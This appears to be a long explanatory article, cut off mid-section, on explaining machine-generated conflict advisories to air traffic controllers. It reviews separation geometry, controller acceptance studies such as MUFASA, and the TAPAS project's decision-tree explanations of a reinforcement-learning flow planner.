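# Explaining machine-generated conflict advisories to air traffic controllers

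## What a conflict advisory is, and why a learned one can be hard to understand

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots instructions, mostly by radio. Engineers have tried for more than fifty years to automate part of this work. One kind of system they have built detects when two aircraft are on course to come too close and proposes a manoeuvre to prevent it. This proposal is called a conflict advisory, and the controller may accept, change or refuse it.

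Resolvers, the algorithms that produce advisories, traditionally followed human-written rules or searched through possible manoeuvres for a good one. Some newer resolvers learn from recorded traffic or from practice in simulation, and it is hard to tell why they produce one manoeuvre rather than another. That matters if controllers won't use advice they can't make sense of. In *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts*, Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues name the quality of such a system's solutions and the transparency of its decisions as two major factors in whether controllers will be comfortable giving up control to it. Three projects under SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, worked on transparency between 2020 and 2022: TAPAS, ARTIMATION and MAHALO. British researchers published further studies in 2026.

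### The controller's task

An en-route controller mostly handles aircraft in cruise. The controller takes over each aircraft as it enters a block of airspace called a sector, guides it across, and passes it to the next sector at an agreed place and level, keeping it clear of all other traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum separation taught to trainees at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. (All miles below are nautical.) Either is enough, so one aircraft can fly directly above another as long as they are 1,000 feet apart. A conflict is a predicted loss of this separation, in which both distances would be below their minimums at the same time.

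Good controlling takes more than keeping aircraft the minimum distance apart. NATS instructors teach a fail-safe method, in which every clearance (an instruction or permission to an aircraft, such as a new heading or level) should keep the traffic separated even if the controller never speaks again. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another. The controller clears it only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, so if the radio then fails, it levels off there and the two stay separated. Clearing it straight through might also have worked, but only with the right climb rate. A controller with this training will presumably hold an advisory to the same standard, and so may judge a manoeuvre to be poor even if it meets the separation minimum.

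Controllers have little time to resolve a conflict. The conflict detector in TAPAS projected each flight 10 minutes ahead, as Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, and a cruising jet covers about 8 miles a minute. In those 10 minutes, the controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution, give the instruction, hear the pilot repeat it and see the aircraft respond, all while handling other flights. There are also many solutions to choose from. Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 headings, and Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, count 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That gives 1,440 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft and about two million for a pair.

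### One conflict, several right answers

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are flying at the same level and the same speed. Their tracks cross at 60 degrees, and each is 60 miles from the crossing point. The aircraft and the crossing point form an equilateral triangle, so the aircraft are now 60 miles apart. At 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, they will meet in seven and a half minutes if nobody acts.

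The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two aircraft will reach if both continue as predicted. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) calls it the most commonly used metric for detecting conflicts in aviation. The CPA here is zero. Now A turns by an angle t while B carries on.

The geometry is easiest from B's point of view. Draw the two velocities as arrows of equal length from a single point. The line that joins their tips is A's velocity relative to B, and it closes an isosceles triangle. Before the turn the angle between the arrows is 60 degrees, so the other two angles are also 60, and A's relative track points straight at B. If the turn widens the angle between the arrows to 60 + t, each of the other two angles shrinks to (180 − 60 − t)/2, which is 60 − t/2. B's arrow has not moved, so the relative track must have swung by t/2. (A turn the other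 way swings it by the same amount in the opposite direction.) A therefore passes B along a line that starts 60 miles away and points t/2 off target. The shortest distance from B to that line is one side of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is 60 miles:

CPA = 60 × sin(t/2)

A can turn towards B's tail and pass behind, or turn the other way and pass in front. The CPA is the same either way, but passing behind ends the encounter sooner because the aircraft approach each other faster.

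| Turn by A | CPA (miles) | Minutes to CPA, passing behind | Minutes to CPA, passing in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5.2 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 15° | 7.8 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 20° | 10.4 | 5.7 | 10.8 |

This calculation assumes that A turns instantly, that there is no wind, that both aircraft hold their speed and level, and that A stays on its new heading until it is past B. None of these assumptions is exactly true of a real flight. The smallest turn that gives 5 miles of separation is about 9.6 degrees, so a 10-degree turn leaves a margin of a fifth of a mile to cover the resulting errors.

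A cautious system would require more separation. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx's slides on a prototype at the Maastricht control centre, lists a required separation that increases with how far ahead the forecast is: 5 miles for the present moment, 6 for a minute ahead and 8 for eight minutes ahead. The 10-degree turn does not meet the 8-mile requirement. A 15-degree turn in front of B falls just short of it, and a 20-degree turn meets it whether the aircraft passes in front of B or behind. Waiting also makes the necessary turn much larger. If the controller acts when the aircraft are 30 miles from the crossing point, 30 replaces 60 in the formula and the smallest turn is about 19 degrees. At 15 miles, it is 39 degrees.

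One controller might turn A by 20 degrees to pass behind B. Another might choose 15 degrees to save A some distance, and a third might turn B instead, because A has to leave the sector on its present track. A fourth might keep both headings and move one aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet, if that level is free. All four solutions resolve the conflict. A controller can therefore disagree with an advisory without either being wrong, and an advisory isn't safer just because it matches the controller's own choice.

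### What a learned resolver contains

A typical learned resolver usually contains a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It doesn't contain the formula above or a rule like "turn the aircraft that can pass behind". The network's input is a list of numbers giving positions, speeds, headings and levels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, with different weights. In one common design, the last layer produces a score for each possible manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre with the highest score becomes the advisory. The weights, often many thousands of them, start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

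Supervised learning trains a network on examples paired with answers. For a resolver, these might be recorded traffic situations, each with the clearance the controller gave. The training program compares the network's output with the recorded answer, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole set many times.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answers. Kent and colleagues describe it as trial and error in simulated environments. The program tries manoeuvres and receives a number, called the reward. For example, the reward might be high when the aircraft stay apart and lower for each extra mile they fly. People design the reward but don't specify which manoeuvres earn it. The program then adjusts its weights to make manoeuvres with good results more likely.

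Suppose a resolver of this second kind advises A to turn right by 20 degrees. It may have learned to do so because the simulator included gusts of wind and 10-degree turns sometimes ended in a penalty, or because the reward hardly counted extra distance, so large turns carried no penalty. The advice might also be an accident of training that would disappear if the engineers ran the training again. The engineers could print out every weight, and a controller could check every multiplication, without either of them finding out which explanation is right. In the formula, 60 is a distance and t is a turn, but a weight of 0.37 in the third layer has no such meaning on its own, because its effect depends on all the other weights and on the traffic at that moment.

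Systems that don't use learning can also give puzzling advice. Kent and colleagues point out that conventional optimisation, which searches for the trajectory that scores best on a mathematical objective, often produces paths that satisfy every constraint but look erratic to a controller, because tidy headings and standard flows are very hard to write into the objective. Reinforcement learning has a related defect, as some agents issue a stream of tiny heading and speed changes that no one would read out over a radio. Rule-based systems are easier to follow, but Kent and colleagues say they rarely check the downstream effects of their manoeuvres. Their own rule-based system is designed to run such checks, so they have some interest in drawing the contrast sharply.

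Zou and colleagues instead use a resolver that searches explicitly through the conflict-free routes, and they describe its structure as a "white box". In tests on a Dutch sector, it took an average of 3.69 milliseconds per path. But they did not test its interpretability with users. An engineer with a few hours may well be able to follow the search, but only a trial would show whether a controller could do so in six minutes.

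### Three questions about an advisory

A controller who looks at "A: turn right 20 degrees" could want to know at least three different things.

A controller who asks *What will happen if I accept?* needs a forecast of where A will go, how close it will come to B, and whether it will conflict with another aircraft. Any decent trajectory predictor can supply the 10.4 miles without any information about how the resolver works, whether the advisory came from a neural network, a rulebook or a colleague. Controllers already have a what-if function, which shows the consequences of a clearance before they issue it, and a what-else function, which shows the available alternatives. SESAR JU's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks*, a summary from the body that runs the SESAR programme, describes the what-else function as especially important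 in dense traffic. It estimates that the whole package of tools could raise controllers' en-route productivity by 1.6% to 5.6%.

A controller who asks the reason for an advisory may want to know why the resolver chose a 20-degree turn when 15 would do, why it chose A and not B, or why it chose a turn at all. The forecast isn't enough to explain the choice, because several other manoeuvres also have good forecasts. A truthful explanation has to give whatever made the resolver rank this manoeuvre first. That is easy to find in a written rule, but with a neural network somebody has to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction may be wrong. One partial remedy, which Zou and colleagues cite from work by Herman, splits the reward in reinforcement learning into meaningful components, so that one can see which of them favoured the manoeuvre.

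*How does the algorithm work in general?* This question covers what data the algorithm learned from, what it optimises and where it tends to fail. A regulator needs to know this before approving the system, and a controller might want to learn it in training, but it is not much use when two aircraft are closing on each other.

It's easy to answer one of these questions and claim to have answered another. A display that shows A passing B at 10.4 miles gives good grounds for accepting the advisory, but it doesn't show why the resolver selected it.

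Inconsistent terminology adds to the difficulty. Valle and colleagues use "explainability" for information about the inner mechanisms of a model, including why it made one decision over others. They first describe explainability as a step beyond transparency, but a few sentences later they describe transparency as the further step, defining it as the ability to present explanations through pictures, text or examples so that people of varied expertise can follow them. For the TAPAS conflict tool, they use "transparency" to mean showing the situations the system foresees, without explaining the model. Zou and colleagues separate operational transparency, which concerns the traffic information a controller needs, from engineering transparency, which concerns the algorithm, and they treat interpretability largely as a matter of how the algorithm is structured.

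From here on, an explanation is information about why the system gave one advisory rather than another. Transparency is how much the display shows about an advisory and its basis, whether or not it explains the algorithm. A screen full of predicted distances is therefore fairly transparent, even though it doesn't explain why the system chose that advisory. An algorithm is interpretable if a person can follow its steps directly.

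### What controllers have today

Most of the tools in use detect conflicts. SESAR JU describes a typical one, a medium-term conflict detection tool that lets controllers filter the traffic and project aircraft positions forward. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that controllers' tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take", and that no system automated that decision.

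The first half of that is a little too strong. In March 2024 the Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced a tool called LORD. According to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers laid its foundations, the tool shows the full range of safe and unsafe actions. It is based on the solution space diagram, which marks which headings and speeds of an aircraft would lead to a conflict and which are free. For A in the example above, at its present speed, the diagram would mark every heading within 9.6 degrees either side of the present one as leading to a conflict and leave the rest open. This narrows the options a great deal, but the controller still has to choose among them.

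EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype, also at Maastricht, would go further. The *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that indicates the conflict-free solutions, proposes the best of them and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carries solutions out by itself. According to Hendrickx's slides, the plan is to fully automate simple situations first and then widen the range. ARGOS was not in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote, and no later publication appears to announce that it has entered service. Even in service, it would not be an example of learned advice. Carvell and colleagues describe its solution methods as heuristics, or rules of thumb, and the only machine learning in Hendrickx's list of requirements is for predicting climb rates and speeds.

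Learned resolvers are still being tested in the laboratory. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes one recent trial of an AI assistant for conflict resolution, which the French civil aviation school ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space ran in a test room at the school. Zou and colleagues, writing in July 2026, think there is "still a long way to go" before machine learning can be used in operational control.

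## Why controllers refused automated advice before machine learning (2001 to 2019)

Controllers were rejecting automated advice long before any of it came from a neural network. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at TU Delft, describes several tools that controllers rejected or came close to rejecting. One was URET, an American conflict detector. A study by Bolic found that controllers rejected it in conflict situations because it didn't reflect how they managed conflicts. Its advice often came after they had spotted the problem themselves, so they instead used it to replace their flight strips and to amend routes.

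Unreliable predictions and false alarms explain some of these refusals, but researchers also blamed how resolvers chose solutions. A typical resolver searched for a mathematical optimum, such as the smallest detour, whereas controllers mostly use rules of thumb and settle for a solution that is good enough. Controllers might therefore accept more advice from a resolver that copied their rules of thumb than from one designed to improve on them.

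### CORA's library of strategies

EUROCONTROL tried automated advice in the early 2000s with the Conflict Resolution Assistant (CORA). The agency planned to let aircraft fly free routes instead of following a fixed route network, which makes conflicts harder to detect and resolve. Kauppinen and Flynn (2004) present CORA as a way to help controllers with that problem while leaving the decisions to them.

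CORA's developers built a library of controllers' own strategies. When CORA detected a conflict, it drew solutions from the library, usually about four, chosen so that most controllers would find one they liked. Westin gives 80% or more of controllers as a reasonable target. The system ranked its solutions on a "quality index" (Flynn and Kauppinen, 2003, *CORA*).

Much about the display was still undecided. EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) includes plans to compare advice given 5, 10 and 15 minutes before a conflict, and to compare lists ranked by quality with lists in a fixed order by type of manoeuvre. A ranked list amounts to a recommendation, whereas controllers using a fixed order must judge for themselves which solution is best.

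Kirwan and Flynn, who studied controllers' strategies for EUROCONTROL, gave arguments for and against having automated systems copy those strategies. Controllers would quickly understand advice that resembled their own thinking, and would more easily notice when the system was wrong. The strategies had also worked in practice. But a system that copies controllers will also copy their mistakes, and may add little. Experts find it hard to explain what they do, which makes their strategies difficult to collect. And if controllers differ enough from one another, no single strategy will suit them all.

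Small-scale tests justified this last worry. Experienced controllers liked CORA overall, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred. They also kept checking the quality of the suggestions, and sometimes doubted that a suggestion would resolve the conflict at all. One good option is more useful than four if the controller has to evaluate all four in the few minutes available. Preferences also varied between control centres, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring level changes.

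### Clear advice that a controller still doesn't want

The next step was to match automated advice to the individual controller, which was the idea behind MUFASA, a SESAR project that ran from May 2011 to July 2013. The project's TU Delft web page, *MUFASA*, uses the term "heuristic conformity" for the fit between human and automated solutions. The researchers later settled on "strategic conformance", which Westin, Borst and Hilburn defined in 2016 as the degree to which automation's problem-solving style matches that of the individual human.

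Style here includes both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but a controller sees only the solution and has to guess the reasoning. If a resolver turns aircraft A behind aircraft B, the controller may assume it did so because A is slower, when the actual reason could be different. Strategic conformance is therefore a match between the controller's reasoning and the resolver's apparent reasoning.

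The researchers argued that controllers refuse advice because its reasoning differs from their own, and not only because that reasoning is hidden. Hurter, Degas and colleagues later gave both reasons for opposition to AI advice in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, calling it opaque and "incompatible with human reasoning".

Suppose the controller would turn aircraft A from the earlier example 20 degrees to pass behind B, but the advisory is to turn it 20 degrees the other way and pass in front. Both turns give the same CPA, which the controller can see on the screen. The controller might even know why the resolver chose to pass in front, but would then have to monitor the pair for nearly twice as long. Westin reports that controllers often like to turn one aircraft behind the other because it needs less monitoring afterwards. More information about the algorithm wouldn't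 make this advisory any more attractive.

### The MUFASA experiment

To test the argument, Hilburn, Westin and Borst needed advice that was certain to match a controller's style. No resolver could guarantee that, so they recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they showed each controller his or her own solutions, presented as the output of a machine.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked in en-route control, three were finishing their training for it, and one worked in a tower. On average they had two and a half years of experience. In the first week, each worked through sixteen scenarios without advice. A scenario lasted two minutes at four times real speed and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic as a distraction. All the aircraft stayed at one level, so the controllers could change only headings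 and speeds.

The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. The same controllers then handled the same traffic again with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had resolved the same conflict safely but had moved a different aircraft, given a different type of clearance or turned the aircraft the other way. Each advisory appeared on a solution space diagram, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or refuse it. In one version of the aid, an unanswered advisory lapsed, and in another it took effect automatically. This made no detectable difference, so the researchers pooled the results.

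The researchers disguised four scenarios as sixteen by showing each in four rotations, with new names for the entry and exit points. Rotating a scenario changes how it looks on the screen but not the angles and distances between the aircraft. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Controller's own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
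|---|---|---|
| Advisories shown | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 192 (75.0%) | 145 (56.6%) |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. The display and the supposed source were the same for both kinds of advice, so neither can explain the gap of 18 percentage points in acceptance. This is good evidence that a mismatch in style is enough to make controllers refuse advice that would have worked.

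If anything, the mismatch was mild. Every "machine" solution came from a controller at the same centre, and the researchers had told the participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict. An optimiser designed without regard to how controllers work could easily produce stranger solutions. However, controllers might have behaved differently if they had been able to use level changes, and the experiment doesn't show in which direction.

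The amount of traffic mattered as much as style. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. The difference between how much they agreed with their own solutions and with their colleagues' also shrank in busy traffic, from about 0.6 standard deviations to 0.3, although this change was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the advice. If they are right, a high acceptance rate may reflect the controller's workload more than the quality of the advice.

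### Why refuse your own solution?

The controllers refused 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25%. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page for the follow-up project, gives 61 refusals, or 23.8%.

This also limits how much the mismatch can explain. Controllers refused 175 solutions, 111 of them their colleagues' and 64 their own. If they had refused their colleagues' solutions only as often as their own, there would have been 47 fewer refusals, so the mismatch accounts for 27% of the total. The true share could be higher, because some of the replays may no longer have matched what the controller wanted to do.

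In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find out why controllers refused automated advice. They first tested whether the controllers were consistent by showing them the same right-angle conflict four times among other scenarios. Seven controllers always steered the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers seem to be consistent in the general shape of a solution but vary in the details.

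This is a problem for the replays, because the first experiment had defined a match by such details: which aircraft, which type of clearance and which direction. A controller who likes to pass one aircraft behind the other might turn A one week and B the next. A replay of the first solution would then count as a perfect match even though the controller now had turning B in mind.

Distrust of machines is harder to assess. Controllers thought all the advice came from a machine, so distrust can't explain why they preferred their own solutions to their colleagues', but it could have lowered acceptance of both. In the follow-up, five experienced controllers were told that some advice came from a human and some from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer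 and closer to their own style, although the solutions were identical. Two also admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with, so acceptance can overstate agreement. The follow-up therefore doesn't settle whether distrust lowers acceptance.

The nine trainees tried two versions of the solution space diagram, one of which gave a fuller picture of the conflicting aircraft. They said the fuller version made the reasoning behind an advisory easier to understand, but they accepted no more advice with it. This doesn't show that explanations fail, because, as Westin and colleagues concede, the fuller display didn't necessarily explain why the system suggested one solution over another. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

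Differences in the surrounding traffic may also have played a part. In the original experiment, controllers had to direct the other aircraft to their exits as well. By the time an advisory appeared, they might have arranged the traffic differently from the first week, which could have made their earlier solution less convenient. They had also had more practice by then. The researchers didn't separate these effects from plain inconsistency.

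Inconsistency is the best supported of these explanations, and Westin and colleagues think it could have caused the refusals. They acknowledge, however, that they may have defined a match wrongly. Either way, a controller's last solution does not always match the next one they will want.

### From replay to a learned style

A replay can only advise on a conflict that the controller has already solved. A useful resolver has to handle new conflicts, so it must learn a style of resolving them or be programmed with one.

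Regtuit and colleagues made an early attempt with reinforcement learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues say the agent resolved conflicts between two aircraft with controller-like strategies based on "best practices". The agent learned its behaviour, whereas earlier work had used scripted copies. But best practices reflect controllers as a group, so, as with CORA, a solution most controllers like may still not suit the individual using the system. Van Rooijen and colleagues later trained a separate model on each person's solutions.

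An automated resolver can reach the same solution as a controller for different reasons. A machine-learned resolver might pass aircraft A behind aircraft B, as the controller would, and then handle the next conflict very differently.

*Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* names two solutions: make the system conform to the controller, or make it explain itself. The first approach had better evidence, but Westin warns that controllers may accept and trust a personalised system regardless of how well it performs. Personal styles can also hinder teamwork, because controllers hand traffic over to each other and need to understand what a colleague was doing. Finally, a resolver that proposes only what the controller would have done can't improve on the controller's decisions.

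In their follow-up study, Westin and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the system would first closely match the controller's own solutions, then gradually move towards better ones as trust grew. By that stage, it would be giving advice the controller hadn't thought of. According to the later paper on personalised support, transparency should help most at this point, but no earlier study of machine learning for conflict resolution had explored transparency or explanation.

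## TAPAS: a decision tree for flow planning and a table for conflicts (2020 to 2022)

TAPAS showed advice from machine-learned systems to the people who would have to act on it. The University of Piraeus built the learning systems, and CRIDA, the research centre of the Spanish air traffic provider ENAIRE, tested them with ENAIRE's staff. The project addressed two problems. In flow planning, a flow manager delays or reroutes flights the day before they take off, so that no sector receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. In conflict resolution, a controller has only minutes to keep two aircraft apart.

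Only the flow-planning system gave reasons for its decisions. The conflict resolver provided a table of facts about each conflict and a ranked list of manoeuvres. After testing both, Valle and colleagues concluded that users need trust in a system more than explanations from it, and that trust comes mainly from reliable solutions. If they are right, improving the advisories is more urgent than explaining them to controllers.

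### Who takes the initiative

The European ATM Master Plan, the plan for modernising Europe's air traffic management, grades automation by level. TAPAS tested levels 1 to 3. At levels 1 and 2, the system gives increasing support, but a person always initiates the action. At level 3, the system initiates the action and the person monitors it.

In the flow-planning trial, flow managers worked out delays by hand at level 1. At level 2, the system proposed delays and the flow manager decided whether to implement them. At level 3, the system implemented them itself, and the flow manager then had to find out what had happened and why. For conflicts at level 3, the system implemented its chosen clearances while the controller watched, ready to take over.

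An advisory in the strict sense belongs to level 2. At level 3 the controller has no advisory to accept or refuse, and would use an explanation to decide whether to step in.

### Setting delays flight by flight

A sector's capacity is the number of flights that may enter it in an hour. Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, count the entries over an hour and start a new count every 20 minutes. The system flags a hotspot when a count goes above 110% of capacity. A flow manager can remove a hotspot by holding some flights on the ground or keeping them low enough to pass beneath the busy sector. Either measure can create a hotspot elsewhere, because a flight that leaves late reaches every sector on its route late. More than 6,500 flights use Spanish airspace on a busy day, so nobody can follow all these effects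 by hand.

For this, TAPAS used a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available choice will eventually bring. This estimate is called a Q-value. For each flight, the network takes in the delay so far, the take-off time, the sectors the flight crosses, the time it spends in each, and where and when it meets hotspots. It produces 11 Q-values, one for each possible extra delay from 0 to 10 minutes.

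A simulation steps through the day 10 minutes at a time. At each step, the program gives every flight still on the ground the extra delay with the highest score, then recalculates the hotspots. Delays therefore build up in small pieces. Flight IBE3340, for example, ended with a 100-minute delay, which the program had added in 23 changes.

All flights share the same network, and training rewards each flight at every step as follows:

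- In no hotspot: C − (delay so far ÷ maximum delay)
- In one or more hotspots: −K × (minutes in hotspots ÷ duration of the day's longest flight)

C and K are positive constants. A flight that is clear of hotspots receives a higher reward if its delay is short, but while it is still in a hotspot, extra delay does not reduce its reward at that step.

Kravaris and colleagues tested the system on some of the busiest days of summer 2019, and also give figures for the delays that the real flow managers imposed:

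| Day in 2019 | Hotspots at the start | Left by the real measures | Left by the network | Average delay per flight, real | Average delay per flight, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 99 | 38.4 | 3.3 min | 13.0 min |
| 8 July | 79 | 81 | 4.6 | 2.9 min | 11.4 min |
| 14 July | 92 | 74 | 4.8 | 2.7 min | 10.7 min |

The network's figures are averages over many runs in which it used only ground delays. It removed far more hotspots, but with about four times as much delay. Kravaris and colleagues warn that the two sets of solutions aren't directly comparable, partly because flow managers leave many hotspots for their colleagues to resolve on the day. A version of the network trained on five other days left 23.7 hotspots on 14 July, and needed another 500 simulated runs of that day to reduce that to 5.

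### Copying the network into trees

The network's weights don't show why a flight should wait another minute, so the team trained a second model to imitate the network using decision trees, which people can read. A decision tree is a series of questions about a situation. Each answer leads to another question or, at the end, to a number, which here is a prediction of the network's Q-value.

The copying went like this:

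1. The team ran the trained network through 400 simulated days and recorded the situations of the flights, together with the network's Q-values. At first the simulation made 90% of its choices at random, so that the recordings would include situations the network rarely gets into by itself.
2. For each of the 11 options, a program grew a separate tree from these recordings. It used a method called stochastic gradient trees, which considers adding a question each time another 200 recordings reach the same end point. It adds the question only if a statistical test gives enough evidence that the predictions will improve.
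3. To imitate the network in a new situation, the program puts the situation through all 11 trees and picks the option with the highest predicted Q-value.
4. To explain a choice, the program follows the situation's path through the tree for the chosen delay and lists the conditions it meets. These are the arguments for the choice. A path through the tree for another delay supplies the counterarguments.

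Kravaris and colleagues give the example of a flight that received one extra minute. Its paths through two of the trees contained these conditions, in order of importance:

| Tree for one extra minute | Tree for no extra delay |
|---|---|
| The flight is in 3 hotspots | The first hotspot is in the first sector it crosses |
| The first hotspot is in period 26 | The second hotspot is in the second sector it crosses |
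| It has 1 minute of delay so far | The second hotspot is in period 25 |
| The third hotspot is in period 26 | The third hotspot is in period 26 |
| It spends 19 minutes in its first sector | It has 1 minute of delay so far |

Period 26 is an hour starting at about 8:30 a.m. Two of the conditions appear in both columns, so they can't distinguish the two choices. Kravaris and colleagues set them aside and conclude that the extra minute depended on the number of hotspots, the time of the first hotspot and the time spent in the first sector.

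This explanation shows a flow manager which facts mattered, but not why being in three hotspots makes a one-minute delay better than none, or better than five. The choice came from comparing 11 predicted Q-values, which the lists don't include. Kravaris and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to understand a decision fully must also look at how busy the sectors were at the time. Each list also covers only one step, so a flow manager would need to read at least 23 of them to follow how IBE3340 came to wait 100 minutes.

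### How faithful the copy was

Kravaris and colleagues measured fidelity as the percentage of decisions in which the trees and the network chose the same delay. Trees trained and tested on a single day matched the network in 89.5% to 96.6% of decisions when the system could only delay flights, and in 92.4% to 97.6% when it could also cap their flight levels. Trees trained on four days in succession did about as well on two days they had not trained on, matching 94.2% and 92.1% of decisions when the system could only delay flights. But training on more days made the trees harder to read, with the deepest growing from 28 levels of questions for a single day to 35 for four days.

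It's hard to tell how much of this high agreement came from learning the difficult cases, because "no extra delay" is probably by far the most common decision. On 5 July, about 77% of flights received no delay of five minutes or more, and even a delayed flight gets nothing extra at many steps. A tree that always predicted zero might therefore match the network most of the time, and Kravaris and colleagues don't report what such a tree would score.

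The trees' account of a whole delay is also less dependable than their account of one step, because small disagreements with the network add up. The changes to IBE3340 fell between steps 4 and 31, which is 28 decisions. If the trees matched the network 94% of the time and their errors were independent, they would match it on all 28 only about 18% of the time (0.94 to the power of 28). Errors probably cluster in particular situations, so the real figure could be quite different.

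Even perfect agreement between the trees and the network wouldn't show that they relied on the same facts. Suppose flights in three hotspots usually also spend a long time in their first sector. A tree could predict the network's outputs equally well from either fact, whichever one the network used.

### What flow managers did with the explanations

ENAIRE's operational staff tried the system at CRIDA for three days in June. They completed eight exercises in manual, collaborative and automatic modes, using traffic from summer 2019. One screen showed a planning tool with the traffic demand in each sector. A second let them compare solutions, see how each flight's delay had built up, and open the arguments behind each step. The researchers watched over their shoulders, gave them questionnaires on situational awareness, automation and workload, and interviewed them afterwards.

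The flow managers explored the detailed explanations with interest while learning the system, but consulted them much less in the exercises. They said the explanations were appropriate but sometimes hard to get to, and that there was too much information, such as how the algorithm had reached its solution at each step. They thought this detail would be more useful for training and certification. For daily work they wanted to know what a solution would do to each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect.

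However, the flow managers did turn to the detailed explanations when a solution was especially complex. The system solved hotspots across the whole of Spain at once, while a flow manager normally deals with one area, such as Madrid, and one hotspot at a time. For instance, a flight that was in no hotspot at the start might be delayed because delays to other flights had pushed traffic into its path. A flow manager looking only at the original hotspots would not see why it was delayed.

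The complexity also made level 2 awkward, because each proposed delay depended on the others. If a flow manager accepted only some of them, the rest of the solution didn't always work. Valle and colleagues report that the flow managers effectively had to accept all of a solution or none of it. The flow managers didn't reject this way of working, but they wanted assurance that the system wouldn't favour particular airlines or countries. A list of conditions for one flight can't provide that assurance, because any bias would show only across many flights.

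They considered level 3 feasible for flow planning and didn't think it would need many explanations. In the automatic exercises, the system handled light and moderate overloads well but imposed very long delays when a sector stayed heavily overloaded. In practice, flow managers handle such overloads in other ways, such as dividing the airspace differently.

### The opaque algorithm they already trusted

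The flow managers were already used to an algorithm whose workings they couldn't see. When they place a restriction on an overloaded sector, EUROCONTROL's Computer Assisted Slot Allocation system (CASA) decides how long each flight must wait. Valle and colleagues call CASA a "black box" that its users trust because it solves the imbalances, and they take this as support for the view that trust comes from continued use of an effective tool.

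CASA shows that people can rely on an algorithm every day without seeing how it reaches each result. It is still a poor comparison for a neural network, because a flow manager can know CASA's basic rule without being able to trace a particular delay, and no similar rule sums up the Deep Q-Network. Kravaris and colleagues describe CASA's rule as first come, first regulated, meaning that it applies measures to flights in the order in which they would enter the restricted sector.

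It is also unclear how far trust in CASA rests on its results. By Kravaris and colleagues' count, the measures in force on 5 July 2019 left 99 of the day's 100 hotspots unresolved. This may be due more to which sectors the flow managers chose to restrict than to CASA, but it suggests that trust may depend on familiarity as well as performance. An unnecessary delay is also much less serious than a failed attempt to separate two aircraft, so flow managers can trust an algorithm on weaker grounds than controllers can.

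The level 1 exercises ran without CASA, so the flow managers had to calculate by hand what it normally calculates for them. This made the baseline harder than their real job, which may have made the more automated levels look better.

### A conflict resolver with no explanations

The conflict trial took place several months later. This time the system dealt with aircraft already in flight. Every 30 seconds it received new radar positions and flight plans from SACTA, the platform Spanish controllers use.

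Its detector projects each flight up to 10 minutes ahead at its present speed. According to Vouros and colleagues, the detector normally projects an aircraft along its flight plan if the aircraft is within 2 kilometres of the planned route and within 20 degrees of the planned course. Otherwise, it usually projects the present course in a straight line.

The resolver uses graph-convolutional reinforcement learning. It represents traffic as a graph, in which each flight is a point and a line joins any two flights in conflict. For each flight, the neural network takes in its level, speed and course, its next four waypoints and the place where it should leave the sector. For each line, it takes in the geometry of the conflict, including the distance at the CPA and the time left until it. In two rounds of calculation, the network combines each flight's numbers with those of the flights it conflicts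 with, giving some of those flights more weight than others. If aircraft A conflicts with aircraft B, A's numbers after the second round also reflect B's conflicts with other aircraft. This helps the resolver avoid turning A away from B and leaving B with a worse problem elsewhere.

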